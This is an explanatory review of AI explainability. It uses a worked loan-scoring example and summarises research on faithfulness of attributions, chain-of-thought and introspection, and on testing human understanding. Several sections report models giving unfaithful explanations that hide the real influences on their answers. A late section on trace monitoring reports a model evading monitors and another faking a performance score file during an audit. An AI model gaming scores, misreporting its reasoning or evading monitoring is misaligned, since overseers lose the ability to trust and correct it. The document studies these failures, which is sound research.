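# Explanation, Justification and Persuasion Between People and AI Systems: What Has Been Shown

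## What explaining, justifying and persuading are, and what makes them two-way

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the 1970s, when researchers built programs that advised doctors and concluded that doctors would not take the advice without knowing where it came from. People now want the same from credit scores, image classifiers and chatbots. But people want more than understanding from a system that decides something about them. They may also want to hear why the decision was right, or to raise an objection and have it count. Whoever runs the system, meanwhile, usually benefits if they go along with the result, whether or not they understand it.

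An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, meant to make someone understand it. A justification gives reasons why an output or decision is right or permissible, whatever process produced it. Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes or does, whether or not the change is warranted. Researchers often conflate explanation and justification, partly because people use "why" to ask for both. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019), a review of social-science research, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics explains why planets are round, but ball bearings are round because of what people wanted them for. "Why did you refuse me?" can likewise be a question about what caused the refusal or about the reasons for it.

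### One refusal, three questions

An invented case, small enough to check by hand, shows how far the three acts can come apart. A lender scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income} - 0.8 \times \text{debts} - 1.0 \times \text{missed payments}$$

with money in units of 10,000, and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. One applicant has an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000 and one missed payment. Her score is 2.0 − 1.6 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the lender refuses her.

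If she asks which inputs mattered, she is asking for an explanation, and the lender can give a full one by telling her that income added 2.0, debts took off 1.6 and the missed payment took off 1.0. If she then asks why a missed payment should count at all, let alone as much as 20,000 of income, she is asking for a justification. The numbers are true of the model, but they don't help answer this question. The lender needs something from outside the formula, such as records showing that people who miss one payment tend to miss more, and an argument that it is fair to hold this against an individual. This justification would be just as good if a clerk had refused her without looking at the score. If the lender instead wants to persuade her to accept the decision and not appeal, a warm letter about how the refusal protects her from debts she could not repay might work without explaining or justifying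 the decision.

People often do more than one of these things in a single sentence. A lender who tells an applicant "We refused you because of a missed payment, and missed payments predict default" reports a cause, offers a ground, and probably aims to get her to drop the matter. The three acts differ in what makes them fail. The explanation fails if the model did not work that way or if she could not follow it, the justification fails if the ground is bad, and the persuasion fails only if she appeals anyway. An accurate explanation can even undermine the other two. If the model had used her postcode, admitting it might have been the quickest way to show her that the refusal was indefensible.

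Miller writes that if an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading people that the decision is correct could in some cases matter more than conveying its true cause. A less likely but more convincing explanation may then be better if it gets them to act in some positive way. He grants that in such cases the explainer's goal differs from the asker's. That should worry a loan applicant. Suppose the lender names only the debts, because applicants take that better than a remark about their payment history. The letter contains no false sentence, since the debts did lower the applicant's score, but if the missed payment was a clerical error, she will never find out.

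### A published formula and a shared understanding

Transparency means that information about how a system works is available, whether or not anyone understands it. The lender achieves it by putting the formula on its website. Shared understanding means that both sides hold compatible accounts of the matter and have evidence that they do, and publishing the formula does not produce it. The applicant may read "0.5 × income" and wrongly conclude that another 10,000 a year would have got her the loan. She would have needed another 12,000, because with 10,000 the formula gives 2.5 − 1.6 − 1.0 = −0.1. As long as the lender only publishes the formula, neither side has any occasion to notice her mistake.

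Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that speakers look for evidence that the other person has understood them "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They call this joint process grounding. A contribution has a presentation phase, in which one person puts forward an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In a recorded exchange that they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yeah, and then she answers no. Alan did not succeed in asking his question until Barbara had cleared up what he meant.

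On this account, silence is poor evidence of understanding. If speakers only watched for signs of trouble, they would often assume they had been understood when they had little reason to. People therefore ordinarily look for positive evidence: continued attention, an "uh huh", or a relevant next turn, whose content shows how the other person took what came before. An applicant who ticks "I have read and understood" has given the lender the equivalent of an "uh huh". If she asks whether paying her debts down to 12,500 would have been enough, she has shown that she can work the formula (it would, with a score of exactly 0). If she says she will reapply after a raise of 10,000, the lender can see that she has misunderstood and correct her. She only needs to understand enough for her current purpose, which is deciding what to do next, and that is much less than an auditor needs.

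Clark and Brennan base their account on conversation between people, and they stress that grounding changes with the medium. A web form offers very little to ground with. It is also unclear how a loan formula could share an understanding, since it holds no account of anything. On a modest reading, the system keeps some record of what the person believes and disputes, and its replies depend on that record. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a method of this kind for planning robots, called *model reconciliation*, in which the explanation depends on what the person takes the robot's model to be and includes only the relevant details. For the applicant hoping for a raise, the explanation would include the missing 2,000 and little else. *From explanations to shared understandings of AI*, a design-research paper, goes further and treats people and artificial agents as active participants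 who construct the understanding together. This is a conceptual proposal, and whether AI systems can participate in this way is an empirical question.

### What two-way requires

An exchange is two-way only if the person can question and contest the output, the system adjusts to what she says, and her reasons can change the system's output or model. Many interfaces that their designers call interactive do much less than this. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz sorted 91 publications, mostly from human-computer interaction research, by the idea of interaction behind each. In the category they call transmission, the user gets one finished explanation. In dialogue, she can ask again, or change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, as in an interface for exploring a university-admissions classifier, but the AI's behaviour stays the same. Control is the only one of these categories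 in which the user's input changes the model. One such design, for criminal justice, lets people adjust the model's thresholds to fit their own beliefs about fairness.

Control is still different from giving reasons. The applicant might say that she never missed the payment and the bank misfiled it. The lender would then correct the record, her score would become 0.4, and she would get the loan without any change to the model. Or she might object to the weight, saying that she missed the payment while in hospital and that such a lapse is weak evidence of whether she will repay. If the lender agreed and cut the weight to 0.4 for such cases, she would score exactly 0 and get the loan. A slider that let her set the weight to any value could produce the same approval, as could a chatbot that gave in because she had asked four times, but in neither case would the approval depend on whether her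 reason was good. The change has to happen because the reason is a good one, which makes this requirement the hardest to meet and probably the hardest to test.

### From rule traces to justifications

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, let users question its reasoning to a surprising degree. Its explanations began as a debugging command that printed the rule in use. The team then had the program translate its rules into English and added the commands WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule that, given three facts already established about the organism, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on its certainty scale) for a particular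 family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the higher goal that this serves. HOW shows the grounds for any listed fact, and for one of them MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

Because the text was translated from the rules the program actually ran on, there was good reason to think it described the system accurately. But the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, says that MYCIN could not follow a dialogue, so each question had to restate its subject, and that the program lacked the knowledge of why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give an example in which MYCIN recommended a pair of drugs for a serious infection and could cite the rule, but the rule omitted that the two drugs work better in combination. MYCIN could therefore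 explain the advice but not justify it. Both chapters also list persuasion among the purposes of an explanation. The history argues that because doctors answer for what they do, they must understand why a recommendation is appropriate and must sometimes be persuaded that it is.

The goal of Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) was justification. Swartout observes that a program can perform well without any record of its designers' reasoning, just as a person can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. He started from a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. It explained how it handled high blood calcium by printing that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, which is no more helpful than telling the loan applicant that the weight is −1.0. Swartout then had a second program write the adviser. This program started from the goal of administering digitalis,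 broke it down step by step using a store of medical facts and a separate store of treatment principles, and kept a trace of every step. When a user asks why the new adviser needs a calcium level, it can answer from the trace. Raised calcium, like digitalis itself, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm, so the program lowers the dose.

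In 1979 Swartout had also sat with medical students and fellows while they used the old program, and noted what they asked. Some questions were about method, some called for justification, and others were about what the program's own questions meant. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. XPLAIN did not address this failure of grounding.

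XPLAIN could justify its advice because a program had derived it from stated principles. A model fitted to data has no such derivation, and by the 2010s these were the models people wanted explained. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, drew up an explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, the goal was systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust, which implies that some trust is misplaced. A set of slides by Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists six questions a user would want answered. They include "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and, last, "How do I correct an error?", which at least points toward a two-way exchange. None of the six is about whether the grounds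 for a decision are good, which had been Swartout's question.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller complained that engineers in the revived field relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation looks like. He surveyed over 250 social science publications on how people explain things, and his main finding was that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), and often leave the foil unsaid. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than switching on the air conditioning, because being hot is an equally good reason to do either. Similarly, the applicant who asks why the lender refused her may mean why it didn't approve her, or why it refused her but approved her brother, who has the same income and debts but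 a clean record. The missed payment fully answers the question about her brother, and anything the two have in common is irrelevant to it.

Explanations are also selective. In the loan case, a higher income, lower debts or a clean record would each have reversed the outcome, so all three inputs could be called causes of the refusal. People rarely want to hear every cause. They pick one or two, and Miller reports that cognitive biases influence which. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, so telling the applicant that most people with her profile get refused would do little to help her understand the decision. Explanation is social, too. The explainer fits it to what she thinks the other person already believes, and the other person may argue back.

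Not everyone accepts the claim about contrast. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher Ruben doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for it if it were. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that a plain question asked from curiosity has no implied foil. These objections matter less to someone building a system than to philosophers, because a contrastive answer needs only the difference between two cases and is easier to produce than a full account. A more serious reservation is that most of this research is about people explaining things to other people. Some evidence comes from software, such as user studies by Lim and Dey, which found that "why not" questions were common. But in 2019 the case for applying findings about human conversation to AI rested largely on analogy.

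### The kinds of explanation in use

A handful of terms recur throughout the research on how well explanations work.

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, here +2.0, −1.6 and −1.0; one can read these off a simple formula, while a neural network calls for approximations.
- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output: with an income of 52,000, the applicant would have got the loan.
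- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer.
- A post-hoc explanation comes after the output, from the same system or another, as when a chatbot drafts the refusal letter for a score it had no part in computing.
- A local explanation covers a single output and a global one the model's behaviour as a whole, so the applicant's three numbers are local and the published formula is global.

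The labels overlap, so a single explanation can be local, post-hoc and an attribution at once. Any explanation can fail because of the system or the reader. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that success depends on an accurate model, an explanation that is faithful to it and addresses the user's needs, and a user who can understand and use the explanation. They recommend first checking faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the output, partly because developers can do this without recruiting users.

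## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

Anyone who doubts that the missed payment took 1.0 off the applicant's score in the loan formula can set the missed payment to zero and redo the sum. Nobody can check a large neural network by hand like this, so researchers mostly test faithfulness from outside. They change something and see whether the effect on the output matches what the explanation implied.

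### Shapley values, worked on the loan

Many feature attributions are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The method needs a baseline, which is a reference case to compare the applicant with. Write *v(S)* for the output when the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. With a set *N* of *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

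$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The method switches the inputs from their baseline values to the applicant's, one at a time, and measures how far each switch moves the output. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order of switching. These averages always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output.

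Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 35,000, debts of 10,000 and 0.2 missed payments, which gives a score of 1.75 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.75. The refused applicant scored −0.6, so the gap to explain is −1.35. Switching from the average income to the refused applicant's adds 0.25, and doing the same for debts and missed payments subtracts 0.8 each. These changes add up to −1.35, and their order makes no difference because the formula only adds things up.

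The order does matter once a model does more than add. Suppose the lender wants to explain the decision rather than the score, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average applicant gets a 1. Switching the debts first lowers the score to −0.05, a refusal. Switching the income first and then the debts gives a score of 0.2, still an approval. Over the six possible orders, the debts and the missed payment each turn an approval into a refusal four times, and the income turns a refusal back into an approval twice. The Shapley values are therefore −2/3, −2/3 and +1/3, which add up to −1.

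Calculating an attribution exactly requires running the model on every combination of switched and unswitched inputs. The loan example has eight combinations, but a model with 20 inputs has over a million, so in practice people estimate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard tools, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple linear model to the real model's behaviour around a single case. The resulting attribution is exact for the linear model, but it is true of the real model only as far as the linear model fits it.

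A counterfactual explanation is much easier to check. If the lender says that the applicant would have got her loan with 7,500 less debt, running the formula once with the lower debt gives exactly 0, which confirms the claim. This doesn't show whether debt was the main reason, because changing either of the other inputs could also have reversed the decision.

### Different baselines and different methods

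The same applicant, formula and method give quite different numbers against different baselines.

| Baseline | Income | Debts | Missed payment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs zero | +2.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Average applicant | +0.25 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.35 |
| Her brother (same income and debts, clean record) | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

All of these attributions are faithful. The top row is the answer the lender gave when she first asked which inputs mattered. It compares her with someone who has no income, no debts and no history, which is an unusual comparison to choose. The baseline has the same role as the foil in Miller's account of contrastive explanation. Choosing it also gives the lender some control over the explanation. If the baseline were people who had also missed one payment, the missed payment would contribute nothing, and the lender could send her a true attribution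 that left it out. An attribution that doesn't state its baseline is therefore almost impossible to check.

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens and interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom ran into it in their daily work. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, since methods with different baselines answer different questions. But when two methods are meant to answer the same question and rank the inputs differently, at least one is wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the explanation methods agree more. That may make the model easier to work with, but agreement isn't a test of faithfulness, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

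### When the system explains itself

Language models add a new difficulty because they fluently explain themselves whenever someone asks. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that people find these self-explanations convincing, but that there is no known true explanation to compare them with. A self-explanation is more text from the same model, which can produce it whether or not it resembles the process behind the answer.

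One way to check a model's explanation of its own answer is to test it on the model. If a loan chatbot's explanation is that 7,500 less debt would have changed its decision, we can ask again with 7,500 less debt and see whether the decision changes. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) built self-consistency checks of this kind for several types of explanation. They found that the results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task, and concluded that self-explanations should not be trusted in general.

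### Planting a hint

In the best-known test of a reasoning trace, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint is the likely cause, and a faithful trace should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that Turpin and colleagues (2023) used this kind of test to show that models can use a trace to rationalise an answer they got from a superficial cue in the prompt. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example that needs no planted hint. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped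 only the genders, it still chose the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender. Before the swap, one credited the woman of 26 with problem-solving skills; after it, one credited the woman of 54 with life experience. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and only comparing the two reveals that they leave out the influence of gender.

Models trained to reason at length before they answer seem to do better. Chua and Evans (2025) found three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the study used only one type of hint (a user's suggested answer) on one set of exam questions. These models are still not fully reliable, judging by the title of Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Mayne and colleagues count among the hint tests.

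*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, so the failures are not limited to tests with artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, and reasons differently each time to get there. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is A longer than B?" and "Is B longer than A?", with a sensible-looking argument for each. Reasoning models again did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

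Two problems limit what hint scores can show today. Mayne and colleagues argue that the tests stop working as models improve, because researchers have no switched answers to examine when a model ignores the hint. They quote Anthropic's October 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. The second problem is randomness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. An answer that switched after a hint might have switched anyway, so a single run is weak evidence. Repeating the question many times with and without the hint, as in the nurse example, addresses this but takes more computation.

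### Measuring which parts of the question mattered

Matton and colleagues turned the nurse example into a general measurement. A second language model lists the concepts in a question (the candidates' ages, say, or their genders) and writes versions of the question in which one concept has changed or gone missing. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept *C* is how far its answers shift, averaged over the altered values *c′*:

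$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where *P(Y | x)* is the spread of answers to question *x* and the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much one spread differs from another. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is how often the explanations present the concept as having mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts in the question. It comes to 1 if the explanations mention most what mattered most, and falls below zero if they mostly mention things that didn't.

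One question from a set built to expose social bias describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it could not be determined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing (EE 1.00), which had a causal effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth (EE 0.00), which had by far the largest effect, 0.64. The question scored −0.34. With the wealth removed, the model frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth apparently made it cautious, though it gave the ambiguity of the scene as its reason. Matton and colleagues suspect the cause is safety training, which teaches models to decline questions like this. The caution may be right, but the model's explanation of it is still false.

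On 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The intervals are very wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the bias questions, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), and GPT-3.5's particular failing was hiding social bias, which is arguably worse than hiding caution. The scores therefore don't show that the oldest model is the most honest. The explanations for individual questions are more useful than the scores. On a question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental status on arrival, which affected its answer more than anything else, and always mentioned her vital signs, which hardly affected it. A doctor relying on those explanations to check the advice would have checked her vital signs instead of her mental status.

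### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another approach keeps the question the same and changes the model's written reasoning. Researchers cut a reasoning trace short or insert a mistake into one of its steps, make the model continue from there, and check whether its final answer changes. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, it should usually change. *Lie to Me* credits this method to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who truncated, corrupted and paraphrased the traces of Claude models. The models could often reach the right answer even from a trace that stopped early or contained an error.

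Sometimes a model's reasoning trace surely has no effect on its answer, but editing the trace to test this gives results that are hard to interpret, whether or not the answer changes. Suppose the trace says that a loan applicant missed a payment, and a researcher changes this to "no missed payments". If the model still refuses her, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the error from the application, which still lists the missed payment. If the model approves her, the edited sentence had some influence, but the model might also have used her postcode without writing it down.

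*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* attributes a more general criticism to Parcalabescu and Frank: tests like these measure whether outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. This is fair, but for many purposes consistency is what a user needs, and the most favourable recent evidence for self-explanations comes from work that accepts consistency as the measure.

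### Whether the stated reason predicts the next answer

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They take a case, say a patient who may have heart disease, and record a model's answer and its explanation. Then they pick another real patient from the same data who differs in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, guesses what the first will answer for that patient, once without having seen the explanation and once with it. The measure, *normalised simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

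$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If a predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 80 with them, it has gained 10 of a possible 30, so its NSG is 33%.

They ran this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, correcting between 11% and 36.5% of the predictors' mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes were due to randomness in the models' answers rather than to the explanations. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have corrected only 78% of mistakes, compared with the 36% corrected using that model's explanations.

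Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It is some evidence, but the advantage is small. GPT-5 models reached 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, and in every family the replacement explanations provided around nine-tenths of the gain. The explanations apparently help mostly because they contain good guesses about how a model would treat a similar case, and only a small part of their usefulness looks like self-knowledge.

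Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were bad enough that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. Explanations helped most on diabetes (43%) and least on moral dilemmas (6%), which is unfortunate because a stated principle is what people would most like to rely on in a moral case.

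This result is better than the earlier literature suggested, and it concerns newer models. However, it is an average over yes-or-no questions in which the models had no evident reason to misreport. The predictors were also other models, so the result doesn't show that people can use the explanations this way. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, still calls self-explanations questionably faithful and thinks it unlikely that they reflect genuine introspection. The two views are more compatible than they sound, because an average doesn't show whether a particular explanation is misleading. A developer comparing models can use a gain of a third, but an applicant with a single refusal letter needs to know whether the explanation she received is one of the misleading ones.

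### Whether a model can report its own states

A model needs some access to its internal states for its self-explanation to be more than an outsider's guess. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this access at Anthropic. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it prepared to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector that stands for the concept. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

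Lindsey counts a model's answer as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also register the state before it speaks, though he had only indirect evidence for this. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, no production model falsely reported an injected concept. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

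In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations from before the word, the model said it had meant the word and gave a reason for thinking of bread. Its answer about intent drew on a real internal state, but the reason was made up.

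Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models and concluded that the models can detect that something is off but can't reliably tell what it is. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Some of the detection is also doubtful, because injection made Qwen say yes to control questions too. At one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes to the question about injection more often than that, and at the layers Lederman and Mahowald trust, more often than to any of the control questions, so they think a genuine effect remains. They call the effect highly sensitive to the prompt, whereas Macar,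 Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that detection holds up across diverse prompts. Either way, a model that can tell only that something is odd can't give an explanation, because an explanation needs the content.

### What a model can and cannot put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a reason why self-reports might be right about some things and hopeless about others. They looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for states that the model could talk about if asked. For each layer they computed the average effect of a small change in its activations on the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones, over a thousand prompts:

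$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation vector at layer ℓ. Combining this with the model's own table for turning vectors into words shows, at any layer, which words the current state disposes the model to say, now or later. The researchers call the states they find this way the J-space.

Researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked first in the readout just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer component with an equally strong rugby component, the model said "Rugby", which shows that its report depends on that component. They then split the vector for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials,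 compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

So most of what represents a concept inside the model can hardly affect its reports, though it can still drive behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The report did not match the behaviour, and sincerity would not have corrected it. Multi-step reasoning, however, did go through the J-space. To work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model passed through an unwritten "spider", and when the researchers swapped in "ant" it answered 6. If this holds outside Anthropic's own models, self-explanations should be most accurate about deliberate intermediate steps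 and least accurate about habits such as grammar or, perhaps, a learned tendency to assume that nurses are female.

### Relying on the trace to catch misbehaviour

Developers also read traces to catch a model doing something it shouldn't. This use depends on monitorability, which is whether a reader of the trace can detect the behaviour. *Lie to Me* separates monitorability from faithfulness because a trace can contain nothing false and still omit a factor that a monitor needs.

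The latest evidence on this measure is OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), which reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it escaped detection. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease". OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company has little reason to exaggerate a decline in its own flagship's monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,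 has written that the ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

Developers who rely on reasoning traces therefore can't treat a good score for one model as evidence about its successor. OpenAI says that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its trace. Reading the model's activations is one candidate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. When the model decided to make the edit, the word "realistic" appeared in the J-space readout, which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that the model meant the fake numbers to look plausible. As the model typed in the false values, the readout showed "manipulation". The readout only covers concepts that fit into a single token, roughly a short word.

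## Checking that the person has understood

The lender's published formula was exact, but the applicant could still wrongly conclude that a raise of 10,000 would get her the loan. A test of faithfulness wouldn't reveal this mistake, because she made it in her own calculation. Asking her whether she understood wouldn't reveal it either, because she doesn't know she made a mistake and would sincerely say yes. Researchers who want better evidence of understanding give people a task.

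### Four test questions for the loan

They mostly use four kinds of task. Here is one question of each kind for the loan formula.

- Predicting the output on a new case, also called forward simulation: "Another applicant earns 60,000, owes 20,000 and has missed one payment. Will the lender approve him?" It will, because he scores 3.0 − 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.4. Anyone who thinks that a missed payment means automatic refusal will get this wrong.
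- Predicting the effect of a change: "The refused applicant could earn 10,000 more a year or owe 10,000 less. Which would get her the loan?" Owing less would, since it lifts her score to 0.2. The raise leaves her at −0.1.
- Spotting an error in the model: "The lender approved a man with no income, no debts and no missed payments. Is anything wrong?" He scores exactly 0, so the model followed its formula, but a formula that lends to people with no income needs fixing.
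- Doing the task better afterwards without help: a trainee who has worked with the model for a month sees an application with no score on it. "She earns 50,000, owes 30,000 and has never missed a payment. Will she repay?" The right answer is whatever she went on to do, even if the formula predicted otherwise.

A trainee who had memorised the formula would get the first two questions right, since they only require her to know the model, but she might still approve the man with no income. The other questions require her to compare the model with the world. If the model had learned a false pattern, an accurate explanation could even make her better at predicting the model but worse at judging who repays.

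The choice of test cases affects the result too. If the lender refuses 90% of them, someone who always answers "refused" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Counting right answers also treats all mistakes alike. Expecting approval for an applicant who scores −0.1 is a small mistake, but expecting it for one who scores −3 suggests that the person being tested has no idea how the model works.

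### How few papers test this at all

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. In 253 of them, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user interview". The researchers read these, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their method on people. That is 0.7% of the total. (The news page of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives 126, and quotes Suh as saying that the team had expected 30 or 40%.)

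The true share is probably higher. The search terms covered "user test" and "user evaluation" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, and the search would have missed papers that mentioned participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found tests with users in one paper out of five. They reply that even if their own search was off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their claims. That is a fair reply, and even 20% would be a low share.

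Many of the tests they did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which amounts to asking "Did you understand?" Questionnaires in user studies have the same problem. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review which found that researchers mainly ask about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Someone could rate a system highly on all of these without being able to predict what it will do.

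### What people say and what they can do

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how far people's own reports can be trusted. They gave 200 people a forward simulation task in which general knowledge did not help. Participants had to predict whether an AI would label a jagged curve A or B. The researchers had added a peak (for A) or a valley (for B) to each curve, which was hard to find among random peaks and valleys of about the same size. A coloured highlight, in the style of a feature attribution, showed where to look but not what to look for. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

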